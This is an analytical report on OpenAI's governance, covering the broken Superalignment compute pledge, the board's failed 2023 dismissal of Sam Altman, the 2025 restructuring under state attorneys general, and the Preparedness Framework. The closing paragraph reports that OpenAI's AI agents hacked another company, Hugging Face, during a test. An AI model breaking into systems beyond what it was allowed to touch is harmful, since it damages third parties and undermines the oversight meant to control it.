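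In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other jobs. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep improving, with more weight on testing the models then in development and less on theories about future ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left by August (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024).

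That summer, five senators asked OpenAI whether it still planned to honour the 20% commitment (*Letter to OpenAI*, 2024, from Senator Brian Schatz's office). NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* reports that OpenAI replied that it would. On 1 August, Altman wrote on social media that, "as we said last July", the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company" (Engadget, *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*).

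That only partly matches what OpenAI said last July. OpenAI did expect many teams to contribute, but it promised the 20% for superintelligence alignment and described work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as additional. If that product work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI can meet the pledge with work it would have done anyway.

OpenAI almost certainly broke its computing pledge if the promise was to the Superalignment team. It may be keeping the pledge if the promise was to spend across the company over four years, a period that ends in July 2027. Altman presented this wider version as the original one, so it doesn't qualify as an open amendment.

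### How good the evidence is

Farrow and Marantz spoke to more than a hundred people and interviewed Altman repeatedly. They said in a WNYC Studios radio interview, *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, that they had found no smoking gun in the memos or elsewhere, only many smaller episodes that followed a pattern. The strength of this evidence depends on who reported each episode and how they knew about it.

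The best-known documents are Sutskever's memo and Amodei's notes. In 2023, Sutskever sent the independent directors a 52-page memo on Altman and a similar one on Brockman. He testified that most or all of the screenshots in the Altman memo came from Murati, and that he hadn't checked her claims with several of the people they concerned because "it didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The Altman memo rests largely on Murati's evidence, so Sutskever and Murati are not two independent witnesses.

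Amodei's notes are closer to first-hand. He wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Altman once told Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, that a senior executive had said they were plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied having said anything. According to a person briefed on the exchange, Altman then denied having made the claim. Altman recalls accusing the two only of "political behavior".

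Amodei was not neutral in these quarrels. Sutskever wrote in his memo that Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that these conditions seemed unfair to him, though he didn't know them precisely, and that he blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. The testimony is useful because Sutskever, though a critic of Altman, didn't side with Amodei and still described Altman as avoiding a straight answer.

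Written records also conflict. According to notes from the time, Holden Karnofsky, a director who is Daniela Amodei's husband, voted against the new structure when OpenAI created its profit-making arm. OpenAI produced minutes that list him as abstaining, and said that several employees remember it that way.

Leike is the most important named witness on the computing pledge. He ran the team, complained while he was there, and repeated the complaint publicly when he left. He made the accusation before he worked for Anthropic. Other former colleagues have testified more generally about Altman's honesty. Murati said under oath that Altman did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government, and The Mendocino Voice (2026) quotes McCauley's testimony that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

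The figure of 1% to 2% comes from anonymous sources. Kahn explains that his sources feared for their jobs or their shares, which was reasonable given the exit agreements OpenAI was using. But the team had only about 25 members, so Kahn's six sources and Farrow and Marantz's four could easily overlap. The sources agree that the team received far less than 20%, which seems solid, but the exact figure is less certain. Anonymous verdicts on Altman's personality, such as a board member's remark that he is "unconstrained by truth", are weaker evidence still, since a reader can't tell what grievance the speaker might have. The NonZero Newsletter also noted that many of the article's attestations were anonymous.

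Some of the allegations against Altman come from rivals. Musk owns a competing company and was suing OpenAI, and Farrow says that Musk's intermediaries, some of them on his payroll, circulated dossiers of allegations about Altman's private life. Farrow and Marantz investigated these allegations for months and found no evidence for them, even though many people in the industry repeated them as common knowledge. That is a good reason not to treat repetition as proof that Altman is dishonest, either. But several of the people who accuse him of dishonesty were present for the events they describe and have put their names to their accounts. Sutskever has interests on both sides. He founded a rival company, but he testified that he still held a stake in OpenAI, that its value had risen, and that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

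### Altman's answer and the case for him

Altman responded in a blog post days after the article appeared, after someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at his house. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes much of the post, in which he called the article "incendiary" and himself "a flawed person in the center of an exceptionally complex situation". He said he regretted being "conflict-averse", which had been very painful for him and the company. He also regretted how he had behaved in the dispute with the old board, and apologised to people he had hurt. According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home*, he accepted that OpenAI now had to behave more predictably. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that at the trial a month later he blamed "misunderstandings" and testified, "I was not trying to deceive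 the board."

Farrow finds the explanation fairly convincing. He told WNYC Studios that he didn't come away thinking of Altman as a villain. He said the conflict aversion was very likely real, and that Altman often believes what he is saying in the moment and very often wants what the person he is talking to wants. This makes Altman more sympathetic, but it doesn't make his promises much more reliable. A leader who sincerely promises chips to a worried researcher, then agrees to give the same chips to a product team, will break promises about as often as one who lied to the researcher.

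An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon defended the company more directly. He wrote that the alignment team still existed, with him on it, and was among the largest and "most compute rich" research programmes at OpenAI, though he too gave no percentage. He said that teams usually dissolve because of people, and that the work had continued along much the same lines. Zvi agrees that this work is real and useful, but he doubts it could ever control a superintelligence and thinks OpenAI spends too little on it. If roon is right, the dissolution mattered less than it seemed, and OpenAI's wider reading of the pledge is more plausible.

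Altman's defenders also dispute parts of his earlier record. Paul Graham, who co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator and later handed it to Altman, rejected the article's account of how Altman left the firm. Zvi, who is generally very critical of Altman, thought Graham's objection didn't contradict what the article said. But Zvi judged Altman's version of the founders' quarrel with Musk to be more accurate.

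### Whether Altman's record foretold the outcome

Someone forecasting in July 2023 whether OpenAI would keep its pledge could not have used most of this evidence. Sutskever hadn't yet written his memo, Amodei's notes were private, and The New Yorker wouldn't publish its investigation for almost three years. The public knew that Amodei and several colleagues had left in 2020, but not much about why. A researcher deciding whether to join the team had OpenAI's announcement and the reputations of the team's two leaders.

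Insiders had more evidence. Directors had learned that Altman failed to mention a missed safety review in India, where Microsoft had released an early model. Sutskever testified that by November 2023 he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so he was already considering it when he put his name to the pledge. The closest precedent was the 2019 argument over the merger clause. By Amodei's account, Altman agreed to a safety demand from a senior researcher whom OpenAI needed, and the company then signed an agreement that undercut it. The computing pledge followed a similar pattern four years later. One precedent from an interested witness is limited evidence, but it did involve a promise that would have required sacrifices to keep.

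The argument against blaming Altman's character starts with the size of the promise. A billion dollars' worth of computing power for 25 researchers comes to $40 million each. ChatGPT was growing very quickly in 2023, advanced chips were scarce, and OpenAI couldn't use the chips it gave the team to serve customers or train its next model. Asked about this at the trial, Rosie Campbell, who worked on another OpenAI safety team, accepted that commercial products needed vast computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to The Mendocino Voice. She may be right, but any chief executive who wanted to keep up with Google would have felt pressure to use the chips elsewhere.

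Scarcity is only a partial excuse, because OpenAI had promised a share of chips it had already secured. A later shortage made those chips more valuable for other purposes, which is when such a promise is supposed to matter. If the figure was never realistic, as Murati reportedly said, then OpenAI was at fault for making the promise, because it already knew that chips were scarce.

Murati's role is harder to reconcile with an explanation based on Altman alone. She supplied most of the evidence that he was dishonest and briefly replaced him as chief executive in November 2023, but she was also involved in refusing the team's requests for chips. So a senior executive who distrusted Altman seems to have made the same choice he did. She was working for him at the time and may have been carrying out his priorities, but her involvement is at least a hint that the pledge would have been at risk under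 someone else.

The leader's record might add little to a forecast about a promise this expensive and this vague. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of ordinary chief executives would fail to deliver on it, which puts the odds of failure at 4 to 1. If a history of deception triples those odds to 12 to 1, the chance of failure rises to about 92%. Knowing Altman's record would have made a forecaster more confident that the promise would fail, but a forecaster who knew nothing about him should have expected the same outcome.

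Altman's record was probably a better guide to how the computing pledge would fail. An honest leader who had promised too much could have announced in early 2024 that OpenAI would deliver 5% and explained why. Leike's team could then have planned around the smaller number or left sooner, and legislators would have known how far they could rely on the company's voluntary promises. Instead, executives repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power, and when senators asked about the pledge, Altman restated it in terms that were easier to meet.

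He could do that because nobody outside OpenAI could check. The company hadn't disclosed how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, how much went to alignment, or which work counted. To make the pledge testable by outsiders, OpenAI would have had to specify a number of chip-hours per quarter on a given type of chip, define the eligible research, and let an auditor see the allocation records. With those terms, the shortfall would have shown up in the first quarterly budget, while Sutskever was still on the board and could object.

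## The OpenAI board's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted what he told them. They had full legal power to do so, but by the following Tuesday OpenAI had agreed to reinstate him. This is the clearest test so far of whether a board can override a leader it distrusts, because OpenAI had designed its board to put the mission first and the directors used their power.

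### The power the directors had

OpenAI, Inc. is a charity, and in 2023 its board governed all its subsidiaries, including the for-profit companies that employed the staff and took investors' money. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, explains that shareholders of an ordinary company can vote out or sue its directors, but a nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to the charity's purpose, and usually only another director or the state attorney general can sue them for neglecting it. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and capped their profits at up to 100 times what they put in.

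Most of the directors were independent and held no shares in OpenAI, so they wouldn't lose money if a decision hurt the company's value. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission, according to The Mendocino Voice. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, but a law firm that OpenAI hired also concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion.

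The four directors who voted to remove Altman had a majority partly by luck. Zvi points out in *OpenAI #12* that the board once had nine members, five of them loyal to Altman. Three of his allies then left and nobody replaced them. If Altman had filled those seats with friends, the four directors would have lost the vote five to four.

### What the directors say Altman told them

Much of the detail comes from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of her account, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Toner later learned that the safety board had approved only one.

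McCauley found out by chance about the missed safety review in India, Farrow and Marantz report in the investigation that Zvi quotes. As she left a meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Altman hadn't mentioned it in many hours of briefing the board. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told Farrow and Marantz that the breach "was kind of completely ignored".

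In a third episode, Altman allegedly told Murati that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo could skip the safety board's review. The company's top lawyer denied having said so. Zvi thinks skipping the review was defensible but misquoting the lawyer was not.

The directors also had complaints unrelated to safety reviews. Altman hadn't told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, an arrangement he described as temporary and for tax reasons. Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that Toner testified she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. Hagey's most serious allegation is that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board because of an article Toner had written, when McCauley had said no such thing. If that is accurate, Altman tried to use a false statement to change who supervised him.

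Toner said in a 2024 podcast that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, making it "basically impossible" to know how well those processes were working (quoted in Meyer, 2024, *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the mud*).

Part-time directors see what the chief executive shows them. They need another source to learn that something is false or missing, and almost everyone who could be that source works for the chief executive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chief executive misleads the board ten times and each instance has a 10% chance of reaching a director by another route. The directors then have a 35% chance of discovering none of these instances and only a 7% chance of discovering three or more, which is roughly what they would need to see a pattern.

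Asking employees about a chief executive is also risky. Murati complained about Altman's management, and by Hagey's account he responded by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she wouldn't share her feedback with the board. Sutskever sent his evidence to the independent directors as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure relied on its leaders to keep the board informed. So the board relied mostly on Altman for the information it needed to decide whether to dismiss him.

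### The five days

On the Friday, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because "he was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no example. They named Murati as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, but wanted him to stay as an employee. Brockman resigned within hours, writing "Based on today's news, I quit" (Fortune, 2023).

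The directors who dismissed Altman didn't tell Murati why, although she was their main source and had just become the company's leader. Hagey attributes their general silence to a wish to protect her. They hadn't warned Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, either. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he was "pretty surprised, to say the least", and thought a director should have called Microsoft first, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

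Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". He told Farrow and Marantz that his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day. According to people on one call, the directors pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception and he answered, "I can't change my personality." He doesn't recall saying it. McCauley testified that the directors had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup."

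Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* describes a deposition in which Sutskever said that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about that weekend's merger talks. Meanwhile, Microsoft helped negotiate Altman's return, but by Sunday those negotiations had stalled over who would sit on the board.

By Monday Microsoft had announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, and it assured OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for all of them. Good Morning America reported that nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. The signers included Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

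On Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, was the only one of the four to stay. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined the board. Altman didn't regain his seat until the following March, when the board also added three directors with experience running large organisations. Rosie Campbell, the former safety employee who testified for Musk, said she was concerned that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

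### What defeated the formal power

OpenAI had shielded its directors from investors' votes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the danger came instead from "superstakeholders", the chapter's term for employees and suppliers who hold a large stake in future profits and whom the company can't operate without. Unlike unhappy shareholders, who can sell their shares, superstakeholders can shut the company down.

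Employees owned shares they had rarely been able to sell. A sale that closed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Ignoring dilution, shares worth $1 million at the old price would have sold for nearly $2.8 million. During the crisis, outside investors were backing out of buying employees' shares and considering valuing the shares at zero. Employees could therefore lose a lot of money because of a decision nobody would explain. They risked little by signing the letter, because Microsoft was offering them jobs and other AI companies were eager to hire them.

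Money probably wasn't the only reason employees signed the letter. Sutskever signed it even though he had recently written 52 pages on Altman's dishonesty. He testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed, Ortutay and O'Brien report, though he also had a stake that he valued at about $7 billion by 2026. The letter is therefore weak evidence of whether employees thought Altman was honest. It does show that they wanted OpenAI to survive, and by Monday Altman's return looked like the only way to save it.

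Microsoft's leverage came from the computing power it supplied to OpenAI. Altman had told an interviewer months earlier that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. Microsoft was both an investor and an essential supplier, and much of its investment is believed to have been credit for using those servers. It also had less to fear from OpenAI's collapse than the directors did. Nadella testified that Microsoft would keep its position in the technology if OpenAI collapsed. "It all just doesn't disappear," he said. "We have agency."

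OpenAI also needed much more money. When the judge asked about the company's early need for capital, Sutskever testified, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer." The investors had no vote on Altman's job, but they could refuse to fund the next model.

By Monday night, keeping Altman out would have left the directors running a charity with hardly any staff. Altman and the same researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft, where the directors answer to shareholders and no charter puts humanity first. Even a director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have preferred to have Altman back at OpenAI. The board's duty to the mission, which made it independent of investors, therefore also gave it a reason to give in. Zvi says more harshly that Altman was willing to destroy OpenAI and the board wasn't.

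In June 2023, Altman had offered "The board can fire me" as a reason not to worry about trusting him. In the inequality K < P + W, the board's power to dismiss him was supposed to be a large part of P, the penalty for breaking a promise. After November, people at OpenAI knew that directors who tried to fire him would probably lose their own seats.

The Harvard chapter suggests two ways to weaken the superstakeholders. A company could pay staff in shares whose number depends on whether it meets safety goals over, say, three years, as assessed by an outside body. It could also sell investors debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission, and use the cash to pay people who would otherwise want equity. The chapter notes that safety is hard to score, that some dangers take far longer than three years to appear, and that few investors would buy the debt.

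### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events surrounding the dismissal. Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board when Altman returned, chose the firm and supervised its work, according to OpenAI (2023). At the 2026 trial, jurors saw texts in which Altman and Nadella discussed new directors. A stricter process would have kept Altman out of that discussion, although the texts don't prove that he picked the people who would judge him.

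The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of their findings and declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman. According to the summary, the directors dismissed Altman because trust between him and them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The lawyers also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and hadn't foreseen that the dismissal would destabilise the company. The lawyers concluded that the directors had stayed within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

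That last finding is weaker than it sounds, since directors may dismiss a chief executive simply because they can't work with him, even when no misconduct forces them to act. WilmerHale also concluded that the 17 November announcement had accurately described the directors' reasons, and the main reason it gave was that Altman had not been candid. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) quotes Taylor as saying that the old board had acted in good faith.

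When Toner described the inaccurate safety information in 2024, OpenAI replied by quoting the finding that product safety was not the reason for the dismissal. That finding is compatible with her account, because a director can lose trust in someone who misreports which features passed a safety review, even if the director doesn't believe any of those features is dangerous.

Outsiders can't check how WilmerHale reached its conclusions, because OpenAI never released a written report, and it isn't clear that one exists. OODA Loop refers to a report that the lawyers submitted, while Farrow and Marantz describe oral briefings. Altman told Farrow and Marantz he believed that every director who joined after his return had received those briefings, but a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors told the two reporters that continuing doubts might require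 another investigation.

OpenAI made some changes that address the board's lack of information. It created an anonymous whistleblower hotline, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a board committee on the mission. The hotline could have helped in the India case, where a director learned of the missed review only because an employee happened to tell her. It would not have changed OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's servers or the employees' financial interest in their shares.

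### What witnesses said under oath

The Musk trial in spring 2026 produced the first substantial public testimony about the dismissal. Toner said there was no single cause and described a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" and said the board was hearing that others at the company were copying Altman's dishonesty.

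Murati's recorded evidence is harder to dismiss than a defeated director's complaint, because she turned against the board during the crisis. She said Altman was "creating chaos" by telling one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She now runs her own AI company, so she has a competing interest.

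The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever said he had talked with Murati "for a long time" about removing Altman. According to ABC7 News, he called the attempt a "Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt. That fits poorly with the "deliberative review process" in the board's announcement, though he could have deliberated for a year and still thought the attempt was unlikely to succeed.

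Altman called his removal an "incredible betrayal". He testified that the directors gave him little justification beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming, Quartz (2026) reports. Nadella also had trouble getting specifics from them, and thought there might have been some "jealousies". He called the affair "amateur city". He denied demanding Altman's return and said Microsoft wanted to stabilise OpenAI, but Musk's lawyers told reporters that he had been instrumental in bringing Altman back. Whatever Nadella intended, Microsoft's job offer put heavy pressure on the directors.

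No court has decided which of these accounts is right, because the jury found that Musk had filed his claims too late (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026).

### Why the dismissal failed

The simplest explanation is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. Sutskever had spent about a year collecting evidence, but they seem to have had no plan for the first weekend. They could have told the staff on Friday that Altman had misreported safety approvals and misrepresented what a fellow director had said. Employees would then have had something to weigh against the value of their shares. The directors could also have secured Murati's support before announcing that she was in charge. Zvi argues that the dismissal was justified and that OpenAI could have carried on under someone else if events had gone differently.

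The directors had reasons for some of the secrecy, though. If they had warned Microsoft, Altman might have heard about it and started his campaign before the vote. It was also hard to explain themselves in public because their evidence came from people who worked for the man they were investigating. Publishing it would have exposed Murati to a boss who might come back, as he did.

The Harvard chapter attributes the failure to OpenAI's structure, though it acknowledges that this is speculative. It argues that the employees and Microsoft would have had the same incentives even if the board had handled the announcement flawlessly. This argument also helps explain why the directors were so isolated. When an ordinary board removes a chief executive, it can often call on large shareholders who want the change. OpenAI's directors had no obligations to the investors and no allies among them.

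These two explanations fit together fairly well. The structure left the directors with so little support that they could have won only by handling the dismissal almost perfectly, and they handled it badly. One case can't show whether perfect handling would have been enough. Murati and Sutskever would have had to hold firm while investors threatened to write the company down to nothing, which seems possible but unlikely.

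A third view is that the directors were wrong about Altman. They never gave him a chance to answer, Sutskever hadn't verified much of what Murati gave him, and Altman attributes the trouble to "misunderstandings". But some of the main allegations didn't depend on Murati. Toner learned for herself about the GPT-4 approvals, an employee told McCauley about India, and McCauley knew firsthand whether she had asked for Toner's removal. A misunderstanding could explain any one of these, but it is a strained explanation for all three. Even if Altman meant no harm, the directors couldn't supervise the company if they couldn't rely on what he told them.

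Altman's return isn't evidence that the directors misjudged him. The employees who demanded it hadn't seen the directors' evidence, and Microsoft said it couldn't get clear reasons for the dismissal. Both would have had the same motives to bring him back even if every allegation had been true.

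## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and its agreements with state attorneys general

OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss Altman in 2023 but couldn't keep him from returning. The organisation at the top of OpenAI was a charity incorporated in Delaware and operating in California, so the attorneys general of those states, who supervise charities there, could also intervene. In October 2025 they got OpenAI to put several of its promises in writing, partly in a form that a court can enforce.

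### How the states gained leverage

In 2024 OpenAI planned to remove its business from the nonprofit's oversight. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review that October. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that she represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser and worked with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general.

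In 2025, OpenAI dropped its original plan and proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would still control. The two state attorneys general negotiated conditions for months before agreeing not to object. The deal closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote that the company had made several changes because of these talks and was better for them.

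The two attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI wanted the new structure so it could raise money and attract staff, and going ahead over their objections would have been risky.

In return, OpenAI was able to replace a structure that capped investors' profits with one that gives them ordinary shares with no cap. Because OpenAI made this change openly, it amended its promise to cap profits rather than breaking it. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, thought the result still went against OpenAI's charitable mission, but its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal.

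### The terms and who can enforce them

The main terms appear in Delaware's conditions and in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. The ownership figures come from OpenAI's *Our structure*.

| Term | What it means | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Power over directors | Only the Foundation appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | The Foundation, through its special shares; the attorneys general, if OpenAI takes the power away |
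| Safety and Security Committee | This committee of the Foundation's board can halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | The committee; the Foundation, under a contract with the company; the attorneys general |
| Mission-only rule | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | The Foundation, by replacing directors; the attorneys general |
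| Notice | The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker rights for itself | The attorneys general |
| Ownership stake | The Foundation held 26% of the company at closing, worth about $130 billion | The Foundation, as a shareholder; California's agreement sets no minimum |

The Foundation appoints directors through a special class of shares called Class N, so it can keep control even as its 26% stake shrinks. Microsoft held slightly more, at about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimated that a fundraising round in March 2026 may have cut the Foundation's stake to about 22%, though the stake's value had risen to around $190 billion.

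The Foundation's directors can also decide to give up the Class N shares, so the strongest term in the agreement lasts only as long as they want it to. The notice requirement gives the attorneys general three weeks to examine such a change and go to court, but doesn't let them veto it. The three weeks don't begin until California has all the relevant facts, and the Foundation must pay for any experts California hires to review the change.

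The mission-only rule is stricter than the usual duty of a PBC's directors. A director of an ordinary PBC could argue that a safety delay would cost shareholders too much, but an OpenAI director isn't allowed to consider that cost. But it would be hard to prove that a director had broken the rule. A director who wanted a quick release for the revenue could say that OpenAI has to stay ahead of less careful companies for AGI to benefit humanity. OpenAI also hasn't said publicly which decisions count as safety and security decisions, as Not For Private Gain points out.

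Either side can take a dispute over the California agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement without the other's consent. The agreement sets no fines. It binds only OpenAI and the attorney general, so an employee who sees a breach can report it but probably can't sue over it. Enforcement therefore depends on whether an elected official learns of a breach and wants to bring a case. To help Bonta's office learn of breaches, OpenAI agreed to make senior company staff available to meet with it every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year.

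California also made the company publish OpenAI's 2018 charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. The charter includes the merge-and-assist clause, so OpenAI can no longer quietly remove that clause from its website. But a duty to publish a promise is weaker than a duty to keep it, and a court would probably hesitate to order OpenAI to stop competing because of a publication requirement.

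### Two boards with nearly the same members

When the restructuring closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

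OpenAI replies that shared directors "avoid fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success advancing together. This argument has some merit, since the directors who dismissed Altman lacked information about the company and had no allies among its investors, and people who sit on both boards should be better informed and have more investor support. But they would also be supervising themselves. If the company's board approved a dangerous plan, the Foundation could overrule it only if nearly the same people changed their minds. OpenAI's main safeguard is to require directors who sit on both boards to attend annual training on their duties to each.

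The overlap is one of several reasons to doubt the Foundation's independence. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that six of the Foundation's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of the six, who had joined that July, ran large companies that were OpenAI customers. The group also found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the company as "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization".

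Both states had required OpenAI to have, within a year, a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI met that deadline seven weeks early, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, and put him on the Safety and Security Committee. California's agreement refers to a "current" director, and OpenAI had said that an existing director would leave the company's board. It added a newcomer instead, so nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still served on both boards.

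Christiano seems unlikely to approve risky plans out of politeness. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 15% over three years. He also asked people to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is a sensible standard for his own committee too.

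Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said it had met no pushback. This weakens Weissman's objection, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed why the committee asked for the delays or how long they lasted. Their length matters because a company might readily accept a three-day delay but fight a three-month one.

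### What Musk v. Altman left open

Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether OpenAI broke its founding promises. He argued that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, and the trial in spring 2026 produced weeks of evidence. On 18 May the jury found that he had sued too late, without deciding the merits of his claims.

The law gives people a limited time to sue, which often starts when they knew or should have known about the alleged wrong. If they sue too late, the defendant can win whether or not it kept its promises. OpenAI's win therefore does not mean that a jury found it had kept its promises.

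The case also shows the risk of relying on a private plaintiff to enforce a charity's promises. Few people have the money to fight such a case or the legal right to bring one. Musk had both, but he also owned a competing company and waited too long to sue. The attorneys general are better placed to enforce the 2025 terms, because the terms are recent and specific and any breach would be recent too.

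### The Preparedness Framework

The agreements with the states set no threshold for how dangerous a model must be before OpenAI has to hold it back. OpenAI sets its own thresholds, High and Critical, in its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, it promises not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. For a model at the Critical level, it also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject them. The Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

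The same update added a clause, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), under which OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

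OpenAI was at least candid in warning that competition could change its rules, and using the clause openly would count as amending the promise, not breaking it. But a safety promise is most useful when a careless competitor makes it hard to keep, and the clause lets OpenAI relax its rules in that situation. If every company had a similar clause, one careless release could lower standards across the industry. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the clause's conditions are met.

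In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI statute and a European code of practice. OpenAI faces penalties under the statute if it doesn't follow this framework. According to Not For Private Gain, the new framework leaves out the Preparedness Framework's rule on stopping development at the Critical level, and it mostly covers models that people outside the company use. That rule, OpenAI's strongest promise about dangerous models, is therefore still voluntary.

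### The Astra slowdown

The framework's Critical level first affected work on a model in August 2026. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached that level in hacking. A model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown.

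On 18 August, OpenAI confirmed a larger pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. (Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.) Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI said it was slowing down because Astra might receive a Critical rating and because, that July, its AI agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

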